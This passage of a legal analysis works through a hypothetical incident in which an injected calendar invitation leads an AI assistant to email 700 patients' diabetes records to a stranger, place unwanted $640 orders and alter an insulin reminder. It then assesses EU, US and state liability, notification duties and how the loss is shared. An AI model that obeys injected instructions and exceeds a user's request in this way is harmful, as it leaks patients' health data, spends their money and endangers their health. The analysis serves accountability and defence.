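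The manufacturer can't limit this liability by contract, so the caps in Apple's and Google's user terms wouldn't reduce the $28,000 claim. In many EU countries a public insurer would have paid the hospital and would take over that part of the claim. The patient could still claim lost wages, and compensation for pain where national law provides it.

### The $640 orders

The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or privacy violations. The changed reminder is arguably corrupted data, but changing it back costs nothing. Leaking the records didn't corrupt them, because the stranger only received a copy.

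European consumers have a simpler remedy for the orders. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, someone who buys goods online from a business can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and standard delivery, though the buyer may have to pay for the return. A patient who cancels in time therefore loses a few euros in postage instead of $640. The right to cancel doesn't cover goods sealed for health or hygiene reasons once the buyer has opened them, so a patient who opens the test strips could lose the right to return them.

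The same directive might mean that the patient was never bound. An online seller must ensure that the buyer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, and any button used to place the order must be labelled accordingly. Otherwise the buyer owes nothing. An order placed through an exposed function may skip the screen with that button. With screen automation, the assistant taps the properly labelled button, and the seller will say that it met the requirements. It is unclear whether an assistant's tap counts as the buyer's own acknowledgement, particularly when the buyer had asked only for an email.

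A patient could also seek a refund under EU payment law if the payment was unauthorised. If none of these claims succeeds, the patient could still sue one of the companies for negligence, but the result would vary by country. German law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss caused by negligence, while French law has no such general bar.

### Who controls the leaked records

The relevant law for the 700 emailed reports is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which places most duties on the data controller, the company that decides why and how to process personal data. Two companies that make these decisions together are joint controllers, while a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The patients have no such duties when they use an assistant for their own affairs.

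The leading case on joint control is *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019). Fashion ID, a German clothing retailer, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the retailer was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had chosen to embed the button and benefited from it. The retailer wasn't a controller for whatever Facebook did with the data afterwards.

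An investigator should therefore assign roles one step at a time. The table gives the likely result for the diary incident.

| Step | Company that runs the assistant | App developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the calendar and the invitation | Controller | None |
| Passing diary entries to the assistant | Joint controller | Joint controller; probably none in the variant |
| Choosing the stranger's address | Controller | None, unless its skill file guided the choice |
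| Sending the report from the app | Arguably a joint controller | Controller |
| All of these steps, if the app runs its own agent | Not involved | Controller |

The second row is the closest to *Fashion ID*, since the developer exposed a function that hands diary entries to another company's assistant and gains a more useful app in return. But the patients asked for their reports, whereas the Like button sent data without any request, and a court could therefore treat the companies as separate controllers. If the diary stayed entirely on the patient's phone and the report went out from the patient's own email account, the developer could also argue that it only wrote the software and never processed anyone's data.

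A model provider that processes data only on another company's instructions is a processor. That probably describes both Google, when it hosts Siri AI's largest model for Apple, and a provider whose model runs inside the diary app's own agent. If the provider used the patients' records to train its models for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use. When a rival company's assistant acts on Android, that company is the controller. Google may have no role in the leak if its operating system only passed the call along on the phone and Google never received the data.

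Data-protection authorities have begun to publish advice on agents. Spain's AEPD issued guidance on agentic AI in February 2026. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies a similar law outside the EU, published a report on the subject in January. Both authorities start from the position that an organisation stays responsible for personal data when an agent processes them. The Dutch authority warned the same winter about security risks in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people were giving access to their email and files. None of this settles how two companies share responsibility for one call to an exposed function.

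The roles matter less to the patients than to the companies. Each controller involved in the same processing is liable for the entire damage if it is responsible for any of it, so a patient can pick the company that is easiest to sue. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or departed from the controller's instructions.

### Security and compensation after an attack

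Controllers and processors must protect personal data with measures that suit the risk, taking into account current technology and cost. The Court of Justice explained this duty in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency and published the data of more than six million people, one of whom sued because she feared her data would be misused.

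The court held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it can't avoid liability merely because a criminal disclosed the data. It must show that it was in no way responsible for the event. The court also held that a person's well-founded fear of future misuse can count as damage.

Because of this burden of proof, the missing Siri record could help the patient, as it could in a payment dispute. The patient still has to show that the company processed the records, but Apple would have to explain why its safeguards were good enough without being able to show how they worked that day.

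The developer would also struggle to show that its measures were appropriate, because the app would email a report to an address the patient had never saved. The GDPR also sets stricter conditions for processing health data, which raise the standard further.

The argument that an attacker wrote the invitation is a weaker defence under EU law than under Section 230. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23, 2025), an anonymous user had posted a false advertisement for sexual services in a woman's name on an online marketplace. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace was a controller for the personal data in the advertisement and couldn't use the EU's protection for hosting companies to escape its duties under the GDPR. A company whose assistant reads a stranger's text and then sends out someone's medical records has done much more than host the text.

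Patients can claim for distress as well as for lost money, with no minimum level of seriousness, but they must prove some damage. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21, 2024), shop staff gave one customer's papers to another and recovered them within about half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse wasn't enough. The diary patients have a stronger case because their records went to someone who was deliberately seeking them.

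The amounts may be small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 each could be appropriate for people who had lost control of data that outsiders scraped from Facebook. At that rate, the 700 patients would receive €70,000 in total. Diabetes records are more sensitive than the phone numbers in the Facebook case, so a court might well award more. Few people would hire a lawyer for €100, but EU law allows approved consumer organisations to sue on behalf of a group.

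The controller must also report the leak to a data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the patients is high, the controller must tell them too. Regulators can impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for poor security, but none of that money goes to the patients.

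### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives injured people no right to compensation, but it may help them show what a company should have done.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to give technical documentation to companies that build products on those models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them against attacks, protect them from security threats and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If Siri AI's largest model began as a Gemini model, Google would have to give Apple that documentation. Apple might also be a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the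 original training.

Stricter duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Such a system must resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate it and must automatically record events, and its provider generally has to keep the logs for at least six months. The provider also needs written agreements with its suppliers about the information and technical access they will give it. The diary incident is hard to investigate because these records and agreements are missing.

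An assistant that reads calendars and places orders isn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act merely because someone could misuse it. The category covers listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, including some medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither set of duties would apply to an incident in 2027 before December 2.

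If a company breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Some of these rules will come from the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Most of its duties start on December 11, 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a weakness in their products. If the stranger's technique counts as exploiting such a weakness, the warning would show when the company knew about it.

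In 2022 the Commission had also proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who have to prove that a company was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. Businesses had complained about overlapping rules, and several governments doubted that the law was needed alongside the new Product Liability Directive. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, objected to the withdrawal.

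The hospitalised patient loses little from this, because the Product Liability Directive already offers similar help. The diary developer is worse off, because only natural persons can claim under that directive. To recover its $35,000 in notice costs from the company behind the assistant, the developer would have to prove fault under national law without any of the new presumptions.

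## Working out the duties when the data are medical

If 700 people's diabetes records leak, the duties in most US cases depend on whether the app is run by or for a health provider or insurer. If it is, HIPAA, a federal health-privacy law, applies. If the patients downloaded the app on their own, the developer probably comes under a separate Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule. HIPAA applies only to certain organisations and does not cover most diaries on a phone, though many people assume it protects any medical record.

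### When the app works for a clinic

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, applies to "covered entities", mainly health insurers and the providers that bill them electronically. Its privacy rule limits when they may use or disclose patients' information. Its security rule requires them to assess and reduce the risks to electronic records, and its breach rule requires them to tell patients about a leak. Many of these requirements also apply to a "business associate", a company that creates, receives, stores or transmits the information on a covered entity's behalf.

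The US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, has published guidance on apps that patients choose themselves. Suppose a patient downloads the diary app and asks a clinic to send lab results to it. HIPAA stops protecting those results once the app has them, and the clinic isn't liable for what happens next. The clinic can't refuse the request even if it distrusts how the app handles data, so a doctor who worries about assistants reading the diary can only warn the patient.

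If the clinic supplied the app, or the developer runs it on the clinic's behalf, the developer is a business associate and needs a written agreement with the clinic. The clinic could then be liable for the app's improper disclosures. It had nothing to do with Siri or the invitation, but it gave its patients an app that would email records to any address.

A model provider can become a business associate too. If the clinic's app runs its own agent and sends diary entries to an outside model, the provider receives them on the clinic's behalf, through the developer. Several model providers sign the necessary agreements, but often only for particular services, so the developer has to check that the agreement covers the model it calls.

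Siri is different because it acts on the patient's behalf. Under the HHS guidance, an app doesn't become a business associate just by helping people get their own records at their own request. HHS wrote this before Siri AI existed, but the reasoning fits an assistant well. So Apple or Google would usually have no HIPAA duties, even when the app's developer does and the assistant's model chose the stranger's address. That would probably change if a nurse used the assistant at work to send patients' reports.

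Crowell & Moring's *FTC Imposes $1.5 Million Civil Penalty* points out that HIPAA can cover one part of a company's business and not another. If some of the 700 patients got the diary from a clinic and the rest from an app store, HIPAA covers only the clinic's patients.

### The FTC's rule for other health apps

The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), which amends a 2009 rule, covers companies that offer a "personal health record". This is an electronic record of identifiable health information that exists mainly for the individual's use and is technically able to draw information from more than one source. The rule therefore covers a symptom tracker that collects the user's location as well as what the user types, but not one that relies only on typed entries.

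Most diabetes diaries qualify easily because they connect to a glucose meter. A diary that accepts only typed readings might not qualify until its developer exposes functions to an assistant. If Siri then fills in a reminder time it found in the calendar, the app is arguably drawing on a second source. The FTC hasn't considered that situation, but it refused to exempt features still in testing, so a function in a preview could count.

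The rule defines a breach as the acquisition of unencrypted health information without the individual's authorisation. The 2024 amendments made explicit that this includes unauthorised disclosure as well as theft. The FTC agreed with a commenter that authorisation must come from the patient rather than the company. The patients authorised an email to their clinic, so the stranger's acquisition of a copy is a breach even if every program on the phone had valid access.

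Congress wrote three exceptions into HIPAA's breach rule: good-faith mistakes by staff, mix-ups between authorised people in the same organisation, and disclosures to someone who couldn't have kept the information. The FTC declined to add any to its own rule, and emailing data to a stranger wouldn't qualify for them anyway. A company can still show, with reliable evidence, that nobody acquired the data. A bounce message from the stranger's mail server might be enough.

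None of these duties depends on fault. Even in the screen-automation variant, the developer has to notify the patients, because it offers the diary the records leaked from.

The duties of the company behind the assistant are less clear. The FTC's closest example is a search bar on a health-tracking website. If the bar carries the search company's logo, the company is a "PHR related entity" (PHR stands for personal health record) and must notify people itself. If the company only runs the search behind the scenes, it is a service provider and must tell the website so that the website can tell its users.

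Siri resembles the branded search bar, because patients know they are talking to Siri and it reads records in the diary. On that view, Apple would owe patients its own notice, as would Google for Gemini. Either company could reply that the patient read the diary using a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit reasoned about Perplexity's browser assistant. If the model ran on the phone, the company could add that it never received the data. If the diary app runs its own agent, the outside company supplying the model is a service provider, unless it also uses the entries for its own purposes, such as improving its models.

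### Two penalties and a contested rule

The FTC's first two cases under the rule, both from 2023, involved companies that had chosen to share data. The agency alleged that GoodRx, which sells drug discounts and telehealth services, broke its privacy promises by disclosing users' medications and health conditions to advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google between 2017 and 2020, affecting more than 500 people. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty. Easy Healthcare, which makes the ovulation tracker Premom, had passed health information to companies including Google and AppsFlyer. It paid $100,000, and the proposed order permanently barred it from sharing health data for advertising, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Second Enforcement Action Under Health Breach Notification Rule*.

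Both companies settled, so no judge tested the FTC's reading of the rule. The cases show that the agency will treat a disclosure as a breach even when no hacker was involved. They are less useful for predicting how it would treat a prompt injection, where nobody at the diary company decided to send the records away or profited from it. The developer would still have to notify patients, but it could fairly ask for a smaller penalty.

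A court might also reject the rule's application to apps. Congress limited the rule to information created or received by a health care provider, insurer, employer or clearinghouse, and the FTC counts a health app as a provider. In a dissent joined by Andrew Ferguson, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak argued that "any other person furnishing health care services or supplies" must mean something similar to the hospitals and medical professionals listed before it. The majority answered that those earlier categories were already so broad that this reading would make the phrase redundant. The dissent has a decent textual argument, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

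In September 2026 the FTC, chaired by Ferguson since January 2025, withdrew a 2021 policy statement that had applied the older rule to health apps, calling the statement "obsolete" (MLex, *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement*, 2026). The withdrawal doesn't repeal the 2024 rule, which covers most of what the statement did, but an investigator should still check that the rule was in force on the date of the incident.

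### State laws that let patients sue

HIPAA and the FTC's rule don't give patients a right to sue, but Washington State's 2023 My Health My Data Act does. The act covers health information outside HIPAA. It applies to companies that decide how to handle the data and either do business in Washington or aim products at people there. People from other states can also sue if a company collected their health data in Washington, as Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) explains.

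According to Troutman Pepper, companies need opt-in consent for any collection, use or disclosure that isn't strictly necessary for what the consumer requested. Reading the diary to prepare a report for the clinic is probably necessary, but sending the report to a stranger is not. The developer would answer that it never chose to share anything. The act also requires reasonable data security, which fits the incident better.

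Patients would have trouble proving a loss. They sue through the state's consumer protection statute, as WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) notes, and must prove actual injury, according to Mondaq's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act*. The statute requires an injury to business or property, so distress isn't enough. The $640 order is a loss of money, but the leak didn't cause it. The plaintiffs in the cannabis case claim a financial injury, and Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unclear whether the court will accept that. If it does, claims like the diary patients' would become much easier to bring.

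The first lawsuit under the act was filed against Amazon in February 2025 over its advertising SDK, which ran inside other developers' apps. The complaint says that the SDK gathered biometric data and locations that could reveal an attempt to get health care, and that Amazon profited from them (Paul Hastings' *Biometrics Litigation Update* quotes the passage). A diary patient suing Apple would be in roughly the same position, except that Amazon allegedly collected the data for itself.

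The developer may owe more under California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which treats a business that offers an app for managing one's medical information as a health care provider. If such a business negligently releases someone's records, that person can claim $1,000 without proving any harm. Claims by 700 Californians would total $700,000, more than all the other losses in the incident combined. California courts have required proof that an unauthorised person actually viewed the records, though a judge might infer this from an attack designed to collect them. The act applies less clearly to Apple or Google, since neither designed its assistant to keep medical records.

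### When the platform's own assistant reads the health store

Many diary apps get readings from HealthKit, Apple's shared store for health data, or from Health Connect, its Android counterpart. Both show a permission screen where the user chooses which types of data an app may read. The user gives that permission to the app, but once the diary has the readings, a function that returns diary entries can pass them to an assistant without showing the health store's permission screen again.

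Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, in the version of February 6, 2026, bar apps from using HealthKit data, or disclosing it to third parties, for advertising, marketing or data mining. They allow uses that improve health management or support health research, with permission. An app must also disclose which health data it collects from the device. These limits address the sale of data but don't prevent the leak in the incident, because emailing a patient's report to the clinic is a permitted purpose, and sending it to the wrong address doesn't make it advertising.

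The guidelines don't restrain Siri either, because they bind developers who submit apps. Apple probably isn't a third party on its own platform, so a developer that returns HealthKit readings to Siri at the patient's request seems to comply. What Siri does with the readings afterwards depends on Apple's promises to its users.

Another rule forbids apps from writing false or inaccurate data into HealthKit. Suppose the developer adds a fifth function that lets an assistant record an insulin dose, and an injected instruction makes the assistant record a dose the patient never took. The diary app would write the false entry, which would then be available to every other app that reads insulin data from HealthKit. Apple could blame the developer for breaking the rule even though Siri supplied the number. The developer could avoid this by marking such entries as unconfirmed and keeping them out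 of HealthKit until the patient approves them.

Recent versions of Google Play's policy have allowed developers to transfer Health Connect data only for limited purposes, such as a feature the user can see and has agreed to, and have barred transfers to advertisers and data brokers. A developer that exposes a function returning those data to Gemini is transferring them to Google's assistant and should make sure that patients have agreed. In the screen-automation variant, Gemini reads the blood-sugar chart from a screenshot. The developer transfers nothing, so the policy hardly applies.

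### What EU law adds for health data

The GDPR treats health data as a special category, which companies may process only on one of the grounds in Article 9. For a diary app or an assistant, the realistic ground is the patient's explicit consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as that. Each controller needs its own ground, so consent to the diary app doesn't automatically cover the company that runs the assistant.

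Health data includes more than the diary. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court of Justice held that what customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online counts as health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. By the same reasoning, an order for $640 of test strips is health data because it shows that the buyer probably has diabetes. The assistant therefore disclosed health data twice, once in the email and once in an order the patient never wanted.

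The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation on access to medical records, will add duties for some wellness apps, mostly from 2029. A developer that advertises its app as compatible with electronic health record systems will have to label it, and the patient will have to consent before data pass between the app and the record system. The regulation doesn't settle who answers for an assistant's choice of address.

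### Who has to notify whom

Suppose a patient writes to the developer on March 1, 2027, asking why the clinic never received a report. Under the FTC (2024) text, a company discovers a breach on the first day it knows or reasonably should know about it, and an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. March 1 is a sensible discovery date because, although one missing email may be a typing mistake, the developer's log would show hundreds of reports going to the same address.

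1. Separate the patients who got the app from a clinic from those who downloaded it themselves, because the developer notifies the clinic about its patients and notifies the others directly.
2. Count the patients who downloaded the app. If there are 500 or more, the FTC must hear at the same time as the patients.
3. Count them again by state, since 500 or more in a single state also means notifying prominent news media there.
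4. Look for shorter deadlines in the places where the patients live.
5. Ask the company behind the assistant, in writing, whether it will notify anyone.

| Patients | Who must tell them | Latest date | Who else must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded the app | Developer, and arguably the company behind the assistant | April 30 | FTC, and in some cases the media |
| Got the app from a clinic | The clinic | Possibly June 29 | HHS, and in some cases the media |
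| Downloaded the app and live in California or Washington | Developer | March 31 | State attorney general, if more than 500 residents are affected |
| Live in the EU | Each controller | Without undue delay | Data-protection authority, by March 4 |

Both federal rules require notice without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at the latest. The clinic's patients may wait longest, because a business associate has up to 60 days to tell the clinic, and the clinic then has up to 60 days to tell its patients. If the developer is legally the clinic's agent, the clinic's 60 days start when the developer finds out.

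Counting the patients in separate groups can also delay notice to the agencies. If 250 patients came from one clinic and 450 downloaded the app, neither group reaches 500, so HHS and the FTC could each first learn of the leak from an annual report, as late as February 29, 2028. The patients would still be notified on the usual schedule.

The developer of a diary app without user accounts may have no contact details for its patients. Under the FTC's rule, an email notice needs a second channel, such as a text or a message inside the app. If the developer lacks good contact details for ten or more patients, it must post the notice on its home page for 90 days or place it in major media, with a toll-free number. The notice should describe whoever received the records. Here the developer may be able to give only an email address and the FTC's sample wording, "unknown attackers".

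Each company may wait for the other to notify customers. The developer may see the breach as Siri's mistake, while Apple may see it as a leak from the developer's diary app. The FTC's text has no exception for a company that expected another to give notice, and each company it covers has the burden of proving that it sent every notice on time.

The developer is the most exposed, because its log contains the evidence and the rule plainly covers it if the rule covers health apps at all. The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per violation, though the GoodRx and Premom settlements suggest that a small company would pay far less than the theoretical total. If the app came from a clinic and the developer stays silent, the clinic may face angry patients and an HHS inquiry over a leak it didn't know about. Apple or Google is exposed only if its assistant makes it a PHR related entity, which no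 court has decided. The developer should therefore send the notices without waiting for that question to be settled, and argue about the $35,000 later.

### When a dose reminder becomes a medical device

The hospitalised patient's case involves a different set of health rules. HHS's *Developer Portal* lists the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act among the laws a health-app developer may have to check. With some exceptions, software is a medical device under that act if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long chosen not to enforce its device requirements against simple apps that log readings or remind people to take medication, but it does regulate software that calculates an insulin dose.

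The diary's reminder goes off at a time the patient picked, so the app probably isn't regulated as a medical device. The stranger's instruction doesn't change that, because device status depends on the use the maker intended. Siri isn't a medical device either, because Apple offers it as a general assistant.

The developer's own design choices could change the answer. If it ships a skill file that tells Siri to move the evening reminder when readings run high, it has designed a feature that adjusts treatment. An agent inside the app that answers "when should I take my insulin?" raises a similar problem. The developer might then need FDA clearance before release, and would have to report a serious injury within 30 days of learning that its product may have contributed to it. Selling such a feature without clearance would give the hospitalised patient useful evidence of carelessness.

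European law draws the line in a similar place. In *Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it doesn't act on the body. Software that only stores readings or repeats a time the patient entered generally isn't. An agent that recommends insulin times would very likely count as a device, and an independent body would have to assess it before sale. That would also bring the agent closer to the AI Act's high-risk category, which carries a duty to keep logs. If a patient were unexpectedly admitted to hospital, the manufacturer would have to report it to the authorities no later than 10 days after learning of it.

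## Dividing the loss among the companies

Suppose the patients win, and a court finds the OS vendor, the model provider and the app developer all liable. One set of rules determines which company a patient can collect from, and another determines what that company can recover from the others. The company that pays first may therefore not be the one that finally bears the loss.

The examples below assume that the OS vendor bears 50% of the fault, the model provider 10% and the app developer 40%. These percentages, like the incident, are invented. They suit a case where the OS vendor built the assistant and set its limits, but the model came partly from another company, as may be true of Siri AI. A company that was both OS vendor and model provider would bear 60%. If a rival's assistant were acting on Android, most of the OS vendor's 50% should move to the rival. The patients bear no fault,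 and the examples leave out the stranger's share at first because he will never pay.

### Collecting from one company or from each

Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole judgment from any company the court holds liable, as *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) explains. Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share. The hospitalised patient could take the full $28,000 from the OS vendor under joint and several liability. Under the several-only rule, the patient would have to collect $14,000 from the OS vendor, $2,800 from the model provider and $11,200 from the developer, and would lose the $11,200 if the developer had nothing left.

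American states differ on which rule applies. The American Law Institute's Restatement volume on apportionment sets out five versions. Besides the two pure rules, a state can spread an insolvent company's share over the other parties, make joint liability depend on a defendant's percentage of fault, or make it depend on the type of damages.

In California, whether a defendant can owe more than its own share depends on the type of damages. According to the California Supreme Court, until 1986 every defendant at fault could owe the whole amount, however small its share. Voters then adopted Proposition 51, which added section 1431.2 to the California Civil Code. In injury cases based on comparative fault, defendants now owe only their own percentage of non-economic damages such as pain and suffering, but they remain jointly liable for medical bills. If a jury added $60,000 for pain and the developer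 was bankrupt, the patient would still get the full $28,000 for the hospital but would lose the developer's $24,000 share of the $60,000.

Strict product liability in California may follow a different rule. According to a 2020 chart of state laws by the law firm White and Williams, companies in the same chain of distribution owe all the damages jointly, though the courts are split on this. Apple and Google could be in the same chain if Google supplied a component of Siri. The diary developer probably isn't in it, since its app is better treated as a separate product.

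In Texas, a defendant less than 51% at fault has no joint liability, according to *Joint and Several Liability*, a guide from ATRA, a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits. On the assumed shares, the OS vendor is 50% at fault, so neither it nor any other company would owe more than its own share. If one company were both the OS vendor and the model supplier, its 60% share would make it liable for the full loss. Whether a patient in Texas gets paid in full could therefore depend on who supplied Siri's model.

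The stranger's share of fault can also reduce what the patients collect, because many states let a jury assign fault to a criminal who isn't in court. If the jury assigned the stranger half the fault, several-only liability would leave the patients without $238,000 of their $476,000. Under the Restatement, a defendant that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong must also cover the wrongdoer's share. This rule fits prompt injection fairly well, but not every state follows it.

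### Recovering money from the other companies

A company that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through recourse, which American law calls contribution. An OS vendor that paid the whole hospital bill could claim $2,800 from the model provider and $11,200 from the developer. A valid indemnity replaces this split for the companies that agreed to it, but doesn't change what the patient can collect.

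The order of payment matters because Apple's agreement with developers caps its liability to them at $50. If the patients collected everything from the developer, the developer would bring a contribution claim against Apple for Apple's share. Apple would argue that the cap covers that claim too, and the developer can't be sure the argument would fail.

A settlement can also shift the loss. Suppose an OS vendor with 60% of the fault settles the hospital claim for $7,000, and the developer goes to trial and loses. Some courts subtract the settlement amount, so the developer owes $21,000, or three-quarters of the bill. Others subtract the vendor's 60% share, so the developer owes $11,200 and the patient receives only $18,200 in total. For economic losses, California generally subtracts the amount paid, and it protects a company that settled in good faith from contribution claims. A small developer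 therefore has reason to watch closely for settlement talks between a larger defendant and the patient.

Joint liability can also make a patient less willing to settle. In Kornhauser and Revesz's example, two equally responsible defendants each have a 50% chance of losing. If the two outcomes are independent, the patient has a 75% chance of winning against at least one and collecting the full damages. The hospital claim is then worth $21,000 on average, compared with $14,000 under several-only liability. Settling with one company gives up one of those two chances. The effect is weaker when the same evidence decides both claims. That is partly true here, because both claims depend on proving that the invitation reached the model.

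### Recourse under the EU directive

For the hospital claim, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes all the liable companies jointly and severally liable. A company that has paid the patient may seek contributions from the others, but the directive leaves how to divide the loss to national law. French and German courts could therefore split the same $28,000 differently.

The directive has an exception for small software makers. A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product can't recover from that company if the company was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market and the manufacturer waived its right of recourse by contract. Micro and small enterprises broadly have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets.

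This exception probably doesn't help the diary developer. It protects the maker of a component, and the diary app is probably not a component of the phone or the assistant. Even if it were, Apple or Google would have to agree to the waiver. The exception would do more for a small company whose AI agent the developer built into the diary, provided the developer had signed a waiver. The developer could then owe the patient full compensation and have no one to recover any of it from.

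If every liable company is insolvent, EU countries may, but don't have to, compensate the patient through an existing scheme or a new one, preferably without public money.

### The party that can prevent the loss most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party will compare the cost of a precaution with that of the accident, and will pay for the precaution when it's cheaper.

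On this argument, the developer should bear the hospital bill, because it could have left out the dose-reminder function at almost no cost. It should probably also bear the loss from the emailed records, since it could have accepted only saved addresses. The OS vendor has a stronger claim to be the cheapest preventer of the orders, because it could see that the assistant had just read a stranger's text and was about to spend money on something the patient hadn't mentioned. In the screen-automation variant, the OS vendor is the obvious candidate for cheapest preventer of all three harms.

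Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 by asking who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the answer. That test is hard to apply here because each company has only part of the information. The OS vendor knows how often injected instructions succeed, and the developer knows how a changed reminder can harm a diabetic.

The argument gets harder when several parties must each take care. Steven Shavell, an economist who studies accident law, analysed accidents that both the injurer and the victim can make less likely or less harmful. If the injurer always pays the whole loss, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. The same goes for two companies. If Apple always covered the loss, the developer would have little reason to restrict its email function. Apple would also have little reason to improve Siri's confirmations if the developer always paid.

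Splitting the loss doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a $300,000 safeguard in the operating system would have prevented all $448,000 of unwanted orders. It is worth building, but an OS vendor that expects to pay 50% of the loss saves only $224,000 and won't build it. Kornhauser and Revesz reach a similar result with two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. Under strict liability, each firm dumps too much because the other pays for some of the extra damage, and joint liability doesn't help if both can pay.

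A negligence rule works better in their model. If the developer has taken proper care and the OS vendor hasn't, the OS vendor alone owes the $448,000, so it builds the safeguard. But this result depends on courts setting the standard of care at the right level, and nobody yet knows what that level is for an assistant. Several-only liability can also undermine the incentive. If a jury assigns half the fault to the stranger, the careless OS vendor again owes $224,000.

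Which rule works better also depends on whether the companies can pay. When one can't, joint liability makes a wealthy company face the whole cost, which gives it a better reason to be careful. It may not make a company of moderate means more careful, because a larger bill adds no incentive if a smaller one would already ruin the company. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect and conclude that neither rule is always better. Apple and Google can pay almost any plausible judgment, so joint liability suits them. It could work badly for a start-up that offers a rival assistant on Android.

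### Three proposals for dividing responsibility

Scholars have begun to propose rules for AI agents specifically. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study agents that work inside a user's account on another company's service. They would place responsibility on the party "best positioned to prevent, monitor, or control the relevant risk", and they divide the main duties among four parties:

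- The agent's provider answers for actions outside the user's request, privacy breaches the agent causes, and missing logs.
- The service that hosts the account answers for negligent security in its own interface, and for excluding certified agents without good reason.
- The account holder answers for knowingly overriding required warnings or deliberately misusing the agent.
- Whoever certified the agent answers for a grossly negligent review.

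In the diary incident, Apple or Google would therefore bear most of the loss as the provider of the assistant. The developer of the small diary app, as the host, would bear a share because its email function accepted any address. The patients would owe nothing unless they had knowingly overridden a clear warning. The paper also suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond.

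"Prevent, monitor, or control" can apply to different companies. The developer could most easily have prevented the reminder change, but only the OS vendor could monitor what the assistant had read, and the two companies shared control. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model doesn't produce a unique liability rule. Their list is a sensible starting point for drafting a contract, but it won't settle a dispute if two companies each failed to do something on it.

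Yao classifies each harmful step separately. A court would ask whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of actions connected that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. Yao treats a step that serves the user's goal by unauthorised means like an independent contractor's choice of method. The user generally isn't responsible for it, but the company that gave the agent so much freedom may be. If the agent pursued a different goal altogether, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for private business, and would hold the agent's developer strictly liable for a defective design.

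The emailed report served the patients' goal by unauthorised means, while the order and the reminder count as serving different goals. Nearly the whole loss would then fall on the company behind the assistant. The diary developer could still owe something, because Yao would also let a tool's provider share liability for leaving out spending limits or approval steps.

Yao's four test cases involve no attacker, so Yao doesn't say how the result should change when a stranger replaces the goal. The framework's treatment of missing records is a bigger problem for Siri. Yao would let courts count inadequate logs as evidence of a defective design and shift the burden of proof to the company that controlled them. Apple could fairly object that it would be punished for declining to store people's medical records. Keeping the log on the patient's own phone would address much of that objection.

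Because nobody can sue an AI system, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes examining how the system operates for evidence about the people who built and used it. The system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A court would then put these findings into a causal diagram connecting the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users, and use it to divide the blame.

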